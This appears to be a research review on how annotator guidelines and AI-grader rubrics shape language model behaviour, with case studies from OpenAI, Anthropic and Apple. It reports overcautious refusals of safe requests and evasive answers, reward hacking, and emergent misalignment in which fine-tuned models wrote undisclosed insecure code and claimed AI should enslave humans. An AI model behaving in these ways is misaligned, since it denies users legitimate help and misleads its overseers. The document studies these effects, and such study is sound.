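Surface features can become more common in the same way. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, so the language model apologised more and more until training collapsed. The phrase "consult a doctor" could likewise spread through medical answers.

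A feature that is rare at the start can become common after training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the starting model produces a good response 49% of the time and a poor one 2% of the time, but the poor one receives a slightly higher reward because of an irrelevant feature. If the reward difference is 0.1, the number of poor responses for every 100 good ones rises from about 4 to 11 after training with β = 0.1, and to about 600 with β = 0.02. A developer who checked the reward model only on typical responses would probably miss the problem.

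### When more training makes answers worse

Researchers call this problem reward over-optimisation. The model's reward keeps rising while the quality of its answers stops improving or falls. Leo Gao and colleagues measured it for learned reward models in 2022, and others have since observed it with written rubrics. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on medical questions, each with its own rubric. An inexpensive AI grader supplied the reward. Every 20 training steps, that grader and a stronger one scored the model's answers to a separate set of health questions.

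Both scores rose at first. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score climbed to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger grader's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. A constant difference in strictness between the graders could not explain why one score fell as the other rose. But the stronger grader is also an AI model, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that its errors could change as the answers change.

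The same rubric produced a better model at step 240 than at step 600. A developer who compares two guideline versions after different amounts of training could mistake the effect of training length for the effect of a difference in the guidelines' wording.

Quality can fall almost from the start of training, as it did for a legal reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026). Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the model's reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, on a larger set of 320 questions, it got 141 wrong that it used to get right and had corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers were also 86 words longer on average and contained more citations, which made them look more lawyerly.

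An imperfect reward can also be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so choosing the highest-scoring response works as well as before. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), most of the damage comes from errors among the highest-scoring responses. In its theoretical analysis, a reward that ranks only the best 10% of responses correctly soon performs almost as well as a perfect one. Late in training, guidelines that help annotators tell a good answer from an excellent one may therefore matter more than guidelines about obviously bad answers.

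Developers can reduce over-optimisation but have not eliminated it. Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each step, so that the model could not rely on any one of them. On science questions, this raised the average score that the stronger grader gave the 8B model late in training by about seven points, but the score still fell well below its peak. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback also slows over-optimisation, but with diminishing returns.

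### Behaviour the guideline never mentions

A change in training data can also affect answers on unrelated subjects. A mild example would be a model adding disclaimers to an answer about a limping cat. The most striking evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow task causes harmful behaviour far outside that task.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. After the same fine-tuning, the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the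 time.

Betley and colleagues then kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for flawed code, for example to use in teaching. This version did not cause similar misalignment. They suggest that the model had responded to the apparent intent of the assistant in the examples. This matters for guidelines because annotators could approve the same response in both datasets, and the model would still learn something different from each.

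Fine-tuning may strengthen a harmful character already present in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of patterns in a model's internal activity common to several kinds of harmful training data. Blocking these patterns during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced broad misalignment. This is strong evidence that the patterns matter in the model tested, though researchers still disagree about the general explanation.

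The effect varies widely between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful or misleading datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training data. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, the average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed.

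Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left parts of it untouched. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each dataset, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

No sensible guideline would call for the kind of data used in these experiments, and none of the researchers tested an ordinary guideline revision. A badly worded rule could still put some harmful examples into the data, for instance if it led annotators to approve confident diagnoses that had no basis. It is unclear how many such examples would be enough to change a model's behaviour in other areas.

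A developer who tests for spillover with a few general questions may also miss it. When Domingues and colleagues put the eight questions from the original research to the models trained on insecure code, the average rate of misaligned answers was 0.00. Their longer discrimination test, which used about 400 items, showed a shift of 0.18 in the same models.

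## Which published cases link new guidelines for human annotators to new model behaviour?

Companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to link a guideline to a commercial model's behaviour. The most detailed accounts come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose researchers have sometimes described what they told annotators and what the model then did.

### Helpfulness first, or truthfulness first?

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF. About 40 contractors labelled the training data under instructions that put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, OpenAI reversed the order and told them that for most tasks "being truthful and harmless is more important than being helpful". The new instructions made an exception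 when one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on labels from annotators who put helpfulness first, then tested it with annotators who put truthfulness first. If a user asked for an advertisement claiming that a herbal tea cures arthritis, annotators following the first guidelines would favour the most persuasive advertisement, while those following the second would favour one without the false claim. OpenAI trained no model on labels made under the second guidelines, so the change affected how annotators scored the model but not how it behaved.

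Some of InstructGPT's behaviour fits the original priority. It usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful, and its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's when a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text. But GPT-3 had received none of this training, so the comparison measures the effect of all the training together.

In other respects, the order of priorities seems to have mattered little, possibly because the priorities seldom conflicted. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, even though the training instructions ranked truthfulness second. Annotators marked 6.9% of the prompts in the reward model's training data as containing sensitive content, although helpfulness and truthfulness can also conflict on other prompts.

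Telling annotators to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about uncertainty, may have had a clearer effect. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it is partly why InstructGPT hedged in some answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result because there were too many unpredictable factors. Annotators may have rewarded such hedging, and the reward model may have learned to reward it too. The instructions for the final evaluations were stricter about one kind of hedge. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should say that she didn't, not "It's not totally clear".

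The instruction could plausibly have led the model to hedge, but the researchers didn't count how often it hedged or train a version without the instruction. They also revised the instructions throughout the project, so the training labels came from more than one version. They called for more study of how different instructions affect labels and, ultimately, model behaviour.

### Evasive answers at Anthropic

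*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two kinds of conversation between annotators and Anthropic's model. In one, annotators asked for help and chose the more helpful of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response. Anthropic then treated that response as the worse one, which gave it its first harmlessness labels.

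Many of the models Anthropic trained early in the project gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Anthropic's explanation is that a response like "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and hard to beat when harm is the only criterion.

Having annotators choose the more harmful response made this worse. With only two options, that choice gives the same ranking as choosing the less harmful one, but the chosen response also became the next turn, so conversations moved in a harmful direction. The data therefore contained little guidance on how to respond well to a harmful request after the first turn. Anthropic had wanted something like a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it.

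The instruction addressed a practical problem with early versions of the task, in which annotators had to provoke harmful behaviour while choosing the least harmful response. Some found this confusing and made errors. The new instruction was easier to follow but gave the model less to learn from.

The instruction was probably not the only cause. Anthropic partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, so the mix of prompts also mattered. The recommendations to seek professional help might have come partly from the helpfulness guidelines. A detailed version of those guidelines said the model should "encourage you to seek expert advice" on important or sensitive questions. It praised an answer about introducing a dog to a cat that ended by recommending a vet, breeder or animal trainer. Anthropic does not make this connection, and it is unclear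 whether annotators had read that version before the behaviour appeared.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic changed its instructions to annotators later in 2022. Annotators who found two responses similarly harmless now had to choose the more thoughtful and transparent one over the more evasive one. This instruction applied only to the tests that compared finished models. The human labels used for training predated it, and the researchers believe those labels probably caused their reward models to favour evasive answers.

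The new instruction seems to have changed the test results considerably. In the earlier tests, a model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness had scored far better on harmlessness than one trained only for helpfulness, but in the new tests the gap was much smaller. The harmlessness score of the model trained for both also fell late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model was becoming more evasive and that annotators were now penalising it for this. Under the old instruction, the same change in behaviour might have raised its score.

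However, Anthropic had previously relied mainly on annotators from Mechanical Turk and the freelancing site Upwork, while annotators from the company Surge AI carried out the new tests. The underlying language models had also improved. The instruction is a likely explanation for the smaller gap, but the tests do not isolate its effect.

Bai and colleagues trained a model that was "virtually never evasive", but it learned harmlessness from an AI grader applying written principles. The result therefore doesn't show what a model would have learned from human annotators under the new instruction.

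### What OpenAI's safety instructions left out

A guideline can also affect a model through what it omits. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that underspecified instructions to annotators can lead to unwanted behaviour, and that the resulting model may become too cautious on harmless requests. OpenAI found this fault in an early version of GPT-4. Part of its remedy was AI graders that checked responses against written rubrics. The report doesn't compare an old instruction with a new one or separate the effect of the graders from that of other safety training, so it gives the developer's explanation but little evidence for it.

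Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that when OpenAI annotators ranked responses to users who had mentioned self-harm, some favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number. That number would not have helped users in other regions. The researchers use this example to show how annotators may fall back on their own assumptions when instructions are incomplete. They don't report how many annotators did this or whether any model learned to give the US number to everyone, so the case is evidence only of an effect on labels.

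The same researchers describe another omission that drastically affected a model. They asked experienced annotators to collect four diverse responses to each request and rate them from 1 to 7, but the instructions did not specify how many of the safe requests should include a refusal as an example of a bad response. Only about a third of the safe requests included one. Across the safety data, refusals appeared as good examples about three times as often as bad ones.

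For example, a programmer might ask "How can I kill a Python process?", meaning how to stop a program. An annotator could collect one excellent answer, two mediocre ones and one confusing one, and rate them all correctly. The reward model would learn which answer was best, but not that refusing is worse than all four, because none of them was a refusal.

The first model trained on this data refused every safe request in the evaluation set. Mu and colleagues found that its reward model gave refusals of safe requests almost the same average score as helpful answers. Although the safety data made up about 1% of the reward model's training data, its imbalance was enough to cause the fault. To correct it, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50, then trained a second model.

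| Training data | Safe requests refused | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Original human safety labels | 100% | 0% |
| Corrected human safety labels | 16% | 1% |
| Helpfulness labels only | 2% | 13% |

The first row is the researchers' description of the initial model, and the others come from their automated internal evaluation. The fall from 100% to 16% is strong evidence that the missing examples caused most of the refusals, because the researchers describe correcting only the data between the two models. The evidence about the wording is less direct, because Mu and colleagues edited the existing data themselves instead of training a model on new labels collected under a clearer instruction. They did later have to explain to annotators what they meant by "diverse" and give concrete examples.

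A developer who checked only the ratings could have missed this problem, because the fault lay in which responses annotators had collected, and every rating might have been correct. Guidelines for human annotators often cover both collecting and rating responses, and an ambiguous word about collecting can matter as much as a wrong rule about rating.

### From refusals to safe completions

In 2025, OpenAI shifted the main focus of its policy on illicit behaviour from what the user had asked for to what the response would make possible. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes both versions.

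| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Does the request seek, or closely resemble a request for, advice or instructions for wrongdoing? | Would the response make it materially easier to cause harm? |
| A borderline request | Refuse | Give general information without actionable details |
| A user who clearly intends harm | Refuse | Refuse, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable |

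Under the new policy, a model asked about the most effective tactics of car thieves can give a broad overview of commonly known methods, but it should leave out details that would help someone steal a car.

OpenAI also changed the reward. One reward model scores how well a response complies with the safety policy, and another scores how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. The final reward is:

reward = helpfulness × safety

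The table shows how this might work for the question about car thieves, with invented scores.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for stealing a car | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| An overview of common methods, with advice on prevention | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

An unsafe response scores poorly however useful it is, and a bare refusal scores poorly because it doesn't help. Indirect help, such as clearly explaining why the model can't answer or suggesting a safer alternative, also raises the helpfulness score.

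To test the new approach, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data. They trained one with the refusal-based approach and the other with safe completions. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in many other ways. For each pair, three to five people reviewed the responses to each of 2,000 requests related to illicit behaviour, without knowing which model had written which response.

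| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: responses rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: response judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| Released models: responses rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| Released models: response judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The helpfulness figures do not add up to 100% because reviewers could declare a tie. In the controlled pair, the new approach also cut the share of responses with the worst safety rating by a third.

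The human reviews are more convincing than some of the automated results. An AI grader rated the new model's safe responses to malicious requests more than one point higher for helpfulness on a 1-to-4 scale. But the grader's rubric gave bare refusals the lowest score, so a model trained to add explanations and alternatives was bound to do better. The human reviewers also preferred the new model, even though they did not see OpenAI's safety policy and used their own judgment of what was safe.

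In the controlled pair, however, the AI grader rated the safe-completion model slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues argue that the additional failures were probably less severe.

OpenAI's safe-completion experiment is the best controlled comparison among the published cases, but it changed the policy, the example responses and the reward formula together. To isolate the effect of the policy's wording, OpenAI would also have needed to train one model with the new policy and the old reward, and another with the old policy and the new reward. If the first had behaved like the safe-completion model, the wording would have been the main cause.

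The comparison also provides little evidence about human annotators. The researchers produced the example responses by giving a language model the policy and having it follow it when answering requests. Reward models then scored responses during reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues don't describe any new human labels made under the revised policy, so the result mainly supports the claim that a developer can change a model's behaviour by changing its safety policy and training methods together.

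Developers can also move beyond bare refusals without changing their guidelines. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on offering explanations and safer alternatives, including SafeSteer, a method that changes a model's internal activity while it writes a response. A more constructive refusal in a new product is therefore weak evidence that its developer changed any guidelines.

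### Conversations about mental health

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. The update covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts contributed, and that the update reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65% to 80%.

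OpenAI defined the desired behaviour in what it called taxonomies. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* describes these as detailed guides to the features of sensitive conversations and to ideal and undesired responses, so they serve the same purpose as annotation guidelines. OpenAI's announcement reports how well the models complied but does not compare the old and new wording, so readers cannot link a particular edit to a particular improvement.

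The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives the share of responses that complied with the desired behaviour in OpenAI's tests. The last column is calculated from these figures.

| Subject of the test | Before the update | After the update | Fall in non-compliant responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% |

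These gains probably overstate the difference that users noticed. OpenAI built the tests around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent normal traffic. A new model that is no better overall but fails on different questions will look much better on such tests.

Estimates from real conversations avoid this problem, but they depend on detecting the relevant conversations. OpenAI estimated that non-compliant responses in difficult mental health conversations fell by 65% in recent traffic. Such conversations are rare and hard to detect. OpenAI initially estimated that only 0.01% of messages contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. The 65% estimate would not cover any kinds of conversation that the detection method missed.

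Clinicians also reviewed responses and found 39% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that the clinicians agreed with one another about a response 71% to 77% of the time. That would correspond to a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.42 to 0.54 if half of the responses were undesired, or about 0.09 to 0.28 if only a fifth were.

Clinicians may disagree because of random errors in judging, which usually make two models look more alike, so the real improvement could be larger than the reported 39%. But if they disagree because they have different ideas of good care, the size of the improvement depends partly on which clinicians OpenAI asked.

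It is also hard to say how much the written guidance contributed. heise online's *ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI had updated its model specs, but the public version is dated 27 October, more than three weeks after the model update. OpenAI may have used similar text internally before then. It also retrained the model, and it published no comparison with a model given the same additional training without the new guidance. The sycophantic GPT-4o update earlier that year showed that a model's behaviour can change substantially even when the written rule stays the same.

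The evidence that ChatGPT's behaviour improved is therefore fairly strong, since the tests, traffic estimates and clinicians' ratings all show an improvement, though OpenAI produced all three. The evidence that new guidelines caused the improvement is much weaker. Writing down what a good response looks like probably helped OpenAI train and test the model, but the experts' other work may have helped too.

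### Apple's disputed revision

The Apple case, by contrast, has a fairly detailed account of how the guidelines changed but no measurement of the effect on the model. In September 2025, Politico reported on guidelines for annotators who were evaluating an Apple chatbot for the contractor Transperfect. iThinkDifferent's *How Trump’s return is reshaping Apple AI guidelines ahead of 2026 launch* says that the annotators worked in Barcelona and that Apple had not released the chatbot. Politico compared a version of the guidelines from March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to the US presidency, with one from 2024.

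| Subject | 2024 guidelines | March 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerance | Harmful, and marked by "a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality" | Section absent |
| Systemic racism | Included | Absent |
| Discrimination | Harmful | Harmful |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion policies | Not on the list of sensitive topics | Sensitive and "controversial" |
| Vaccines and elections | Not on the list | Sensitive |
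| Disputed territories | Sensitive, in general terms | Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan also listed by name |

The table combines accounts of Politico's report by MobileSyrup (2025) and 9to5Mac. The list of sensitive topics already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights. The new version also gave annotators more detailed instructions for handling questions about Trump, but according to 9to5Mac it did not change how the model should ultimately respond. Particle News reports that a new category of sensitive questions covered Apple, its executives and its reputation.

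Apple denied changing its approach and said its work followed its published principles on responsible AI. Transperfect also denied the allegations and said it had received more than 70 routine guideline updates over the past year. These denials are mainly about the significance of the revision, since a company can rewrite a section of its guidelines while believing that its principles have not changed.

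AppleInsider argued that the revision only kept the list of topics up to date, and that nothing in Politico's report showed that Apple had deliberately adapted the guidelines to suit Trump. The timing is compatible with both political pressure and routine maintenance. Knowing Apple's motive wouldn't tell us how the revision affected the model.

That effect is hard to predict from the wording. Suppose a user asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism. An annotator who reads that vaccines are a sensitive topic might check the answer's accuracy more carefully and favour a clear "no". Another might think "sensitive" means the model should avoid taking sides, and favour a hedged answer. The label "controversial" could have similarly mixed effects on answers about diversity policies.

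No one has published labels made under both versions of Apple's guidelines, or responses from models trained on each. Apple hadn't released the chatbot, so outsiders couldn't compare its answers before and after March 2025. The case is therefore evidence that a developer can change its guidelines on political subjects without public notice, but not that Apple's model changed.

### Which cases provide the strongest evidence?

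This section ranks the cases below by how well each one connects instructions for human annotators to a trained model's behaviour. A large change in behaviour counts for less if the developer also changed many other things. Cases where nobody measured the model rank low, even if the change in wording is well documented.

| Rank | Case | Evidence for a link | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI's model that refused every safe request | Correcting the missing examples and retraining cut refusals to 16% | The researchers edited the data and did not test a new instruction |
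| 2 | Safe completions | A controlled pair of models behaved differently | The policy, examples and reward changed together, with no new human labels described |
| 3 | Anthropic's evasive models | The instruction offers a detailed explanation for the behaviour | Anthropic used the later instruction only in tests |
| 4 | Sensitive conversations | Several measures improved after OpenAI wrote new guidance | OpenAI also retrained the model and did not isolate the guidance |
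| 5 | InstructGPT's hedging | The researchers suspected a specific instruction | They did not measure or test the effect |
| 6 | GPT-4's excess caution | OpenAI blamed underspecified instructions in general | It did not compare two instructions |
| 7 | The US suicide hotline | Some annotators favoured the US number | The researchers reported no effect on a model |
| 8 | InstructGPT's change of priorities | The old and new priorities are known | OpenAI trained no model under the new ones |
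| 9 | Apple's revision | News reports describe the old and new wording | Nobody measured the model, and Apple disputes that its approach changed |

The case of the model that refused everything ranks first here because its data came from human annotators, and because the researchers found a specific gap in the instructions, corrected the resulting data and trained the model again. Safe completions ranks second, but it would rank first as evidence that a developer can change a model by rewriting its safety policy and redesigning the training to match.

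## What changes when an AI model grades by the guidelines?

An AI grader receives the guidelines as text each time it scores a response, so their exact words become part of the reward. The grader usually works from a rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the standard formula for turning a rubric into a reward:

reward = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

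Each *s* is the grader's score for one criterion, often 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and each *w* is that criterion's weight.

Suppose a developer grades answers to the dizziness question by three criteria. Response A names three possible causes and ends with "See a doctor if you notice any warning signs." Response B names only one likely cause, without presenting it as certain, and tells the user to see a doctor if they faint or have chest pain.

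| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names more than one possible cause | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Does not state a diagnosis as fact | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions warning signs | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **1.0** | **0.8** |
| **Reward if the third criterion reads "Lists warning signs"** | | **0.6** | **0.8** |

Response A refers to warning signs without naming any, so changing "mentions" to "lists" flips one verdict and reverses the ranking. If these were the only two responses in a GRPO group, training would favour A under "mentions" and B equally strongly under "lists".

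Some developers use a more complex formula. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) divides criteria into three groups: required ones, bonuses that add to the reward when met, and penalties that subtract from it when violated. Moving "Lists warning signs" from the required group to the bonus group would change the reward even though the criterion's wording stayed the same.

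An edit to the guidelines can take effect at once, even during a training run, because there are no annotators to retrain. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises a rubric while a model is training on it. Preparing a revision took about 11 minutes, roughly as long as one training step. That speed depends on having one rubric for all questions. Many developers write a separate rubric for each question, so a new medical rule would reach the model only after a person or another AI model had updated every rubric it affects.

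### Do graders notice a paraphrase?

Ideally, paraphrasing a grading prompt would not change the scores. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using five language models as graders. For each grading task, they took an existing prompt and had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases. For example, one prompt asked whether a response was "understandable", and a paraphrase asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". Human reviewers rated the extent to which pairs of prompts required the same task, giving an average of 76 out of 100. The experiment covered 825 combinations of task, grader and prompt across 12 datasets.

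The researchers set the graders' temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, close to zero. They also had ten freelancers rate 650 items under the same paraphrased instructions.

| Who graded, and what varied | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| AI graders, same prompt five times | 0.89 |
| AI graders, same prompt five times, temperature 0.7 | 0.39 |
| AI graders, five paraphrases | 0.40 |
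| People, paraphrased instructions | 0.80 |

Paraphrasing the prompt reduced agreement about as much as raising the temperature did. The size of the drop is uncertain, because Subasic and colleagues give an average of 0.40 in their main results table and 0.24 in their text. The comparison with people is also uncertain. People's agreement was only 0.63 by Krippendorff's alpha, and the researchers rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1. If they did not rescale the graders' figures in the same way, people's advantage is overstated.

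Graders also differed widely, which the averages don't show. When checking whether an answer followed from supplied evidence, Kimi-K2.5 gave grades that hardly changed across paraphrases (0.90), while GPT-4o's were much less consistent (0.55). Graders were generally more consistent on such tasks than on open-ended ones like judging the quality of a conversation.

Paraphrasing the prompt could also change which of four models ranked first. On one set of factual questions, models changed places in 43% of comparisons between prompts, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, but on one set of conversations the ranking never changed. Grades for factual correctness were among the more stable, so the rankings may have changed because the four models were nearly equal on those questions. When a developer uses an AI grader to compare models trained under two guideline versions, the wording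 of the test prompt could likewise decide which version appears better.

As a remedy, the researchers tried combining the scores from all five prompts. On three datasets with public human ratings, scores from the default prompt correlated with people's scores at 0.42 to 0.49, and averaging over the five prompts raised this to 0.54 or 0.55. Keeping only the items on which more than half of the prompts gave the same score raised it further on two of the datasets, to 0.62 and 0.63. That further gain probably comes partly from leaving out hard items, since only 59% of items on tasks with graded scales had such a majority. Subasic and colleagues did not compare using five prompts with running one prompt five times, and they acknowledge that some of the benefit may come from repetition. They reduced the number of calls per item from five to about two by training a small classifier to predict which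 items needed the extra prompts.

### Reversing the numbers and reordering the criteria

Even the numbers on a scale can affect the grades a model gives. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the description of each quality level but reversed the numbering, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and then subtracted the reversed scores from 6 to convert them back. A grader that went by the descriptions would give the same result either way.

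Graders don't always give the same scores under the same rubric, so the researchers also ran the original rubric twice. They measured the effect of reversing the rubric as the agreement between the two identical runs minus the agreement between the original and reversed runs. The results for two graders of news summaries show why the repeat run was needed.

| Grader | Same rubric twice | Original and reversed | Difference |
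|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 points |

The differences come from unrounded figures. GPT-5.4 was already inconsistent, and reversal made little difference to it, whereas Gemma was almost perfectly consistent until the numbers changed. Comparing only the original and reversed scores hides this and makes the two graders look equally robust.

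Across seven graders and five benchmarks, reversal lowered agreement beyond ordinary inconsistency in 34 of the 35 combinations, and by more than two percentage points in 30. GPT-5.4 was less affected than the older GPT-4o-mini on all five benchmarks, but larger models were not reliably less affected than smaller ones. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 was more affected than the 27-billion-parameter version on four benchmarks.

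Six of the seven graders were least affected when checking a summary's consistency with its source, and more affected when judging its coherence or relevance. This fits the paraphrasing experiment's results and suggests that editing a rubric would change grades less for a criterion like "names more than one possible cause" than for one like "is appropriately cautious". Safety was an exception on another benchmark, where it was among the most affected abilities although its criteria were fairly explicit.

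Averaging the scores from both directions takes twice as much compute but removes the need to choose a direction. It brought individual scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, usually only slightly. Accuracy at picking the better of two responses rose in 17 of 21 cases. Some of that gain may come from the half-points that averaging produces, which break ties.

In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini three versions of a rubric (the original, one with the criteria in reverse order, and a paraphrase) and compared its scores with human ones. Methods in which the grader read the raw rubric tended to shift more than their own system, RULERS, though the gap was smaller for short, simple rubrics. This evidence is weaker than that from the other two studies because they tested only one small grader and reported these results only as a graph.

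RULERS has a language model turn the rubric into a checklist once, then stores the checklist with a hash, a short code that would reveal any later change, and uses it for every response. The grader has to cite evidence from the response, and a final step adjusts its scores to match human scores on 200 examples. That adjustment may explain some of the stability, since it can correct a grader that becomes uniformly stricter when the rubric is reworded.

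Locking the checklist prevents accidental variation within one version of the rubric, but not between versions. Hong and colleagues note that the language model may not produce the same checklist twice. If a developer corrected a typo in the rubric and generated a new checklist, the scores could change for reasons unrelated to the correction.

### Are people any steadier?

Few researchers have tested the same guideline edits on both human annotators and AI models. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) compares people with five language models, using ten versions of the instructions for rating how offensive a text is and ten for naming the emotion it expresses. Ten people labelled each item under each version, and each model answered 100 times. The table shows which changes significantly shifted people's answers.

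| Change to the instructions | Offensiveness | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Different labels or a different scale | Yes | Yes |
| Same labels in another order | Yes | No |
| Added definitions | Yes | No |
| Request for a confidence score | Yes | No |
| Typing errors in the labels | No | Yes |
| Plea to be careful | No | Yes |
| Labels in capitals | No | No |
| "And" in place of "or" before the last label | No | No |

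The exact edits sometimes differed between tasks, which may explain some of the inconsistency. The researchers also ran 18 tests, so about one might look significant by chance, and three of the eight significant results were barely significant.

Li and colleagues measured how far each edit to the instructions moved the distribution of answers from the original distribution, where 0 means no difference. The average distance was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. This doesn't mean that people were more sensitive to the edits, because two groups of ten people would give noticeably different answers even under identical instructions. The variation between edits is more informative. The distance hardly varied from edit to edit for people (a standard deviation of 0.03), but it varied widely for models (0.14). Reversed labels and typing errors, in particular, changed models' answers more than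 people's.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have ignored the instructions once they knew the task, which may partly explain why people's labels were steadier than the models'. Ignoring the instructions protects labels from a careless edit, but it would also weaken the effect of an edit the developer wanted. The figures may not hold for current graders, because the models in this experiment were small or are now old and the researchers used a temperature of 0.6.

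### What reaches the trained model?

The experiments on paraphrasing, numbering and order measured graders' scores, but none trained a model on those scores. In training, a shift that affects every response equally would cancel out, and random flips would mostly average out. But a training run normally keeps one wording for a long time, so a quirk that looks random across five paraphrases can be a steady incentive when the run uses only one of them.

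An edit to a criterion can also fail because the grader doesn't check closely whether a response meets it. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever had met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, they gave credit in 93% and 95%. Deleting the relevant content therefore lowered these rates, but by less than it should have. In most of the cases where the responses had earned credit, replacing "mentions" with "lists" in the criterion might have changed nothing. Similarly, the small grader tested by Bagaria and colleagues often failed to reverse its verdict when the criterion was reversed.

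Evidence about trained models begins with Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model criticised and revised its own answers using written principles, then learned to imitate the revisions. Next, an AI grader used the principles to choose the better response in each pair, and its choices were used to train a reward model. An edited principle therefore affected the final model only after responses were regraded and a new reward model was trained, which is slower than scoring responses directly with a rubric.

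Shan and Shao recount that too much of this training produced boilerplate and overly harsh replies. Bai and colleagues responded partly by rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory answers. They thought the model's behaviour improved, but this was a qualitative impression, and the rewrite changed the principles' content as well as their wording.

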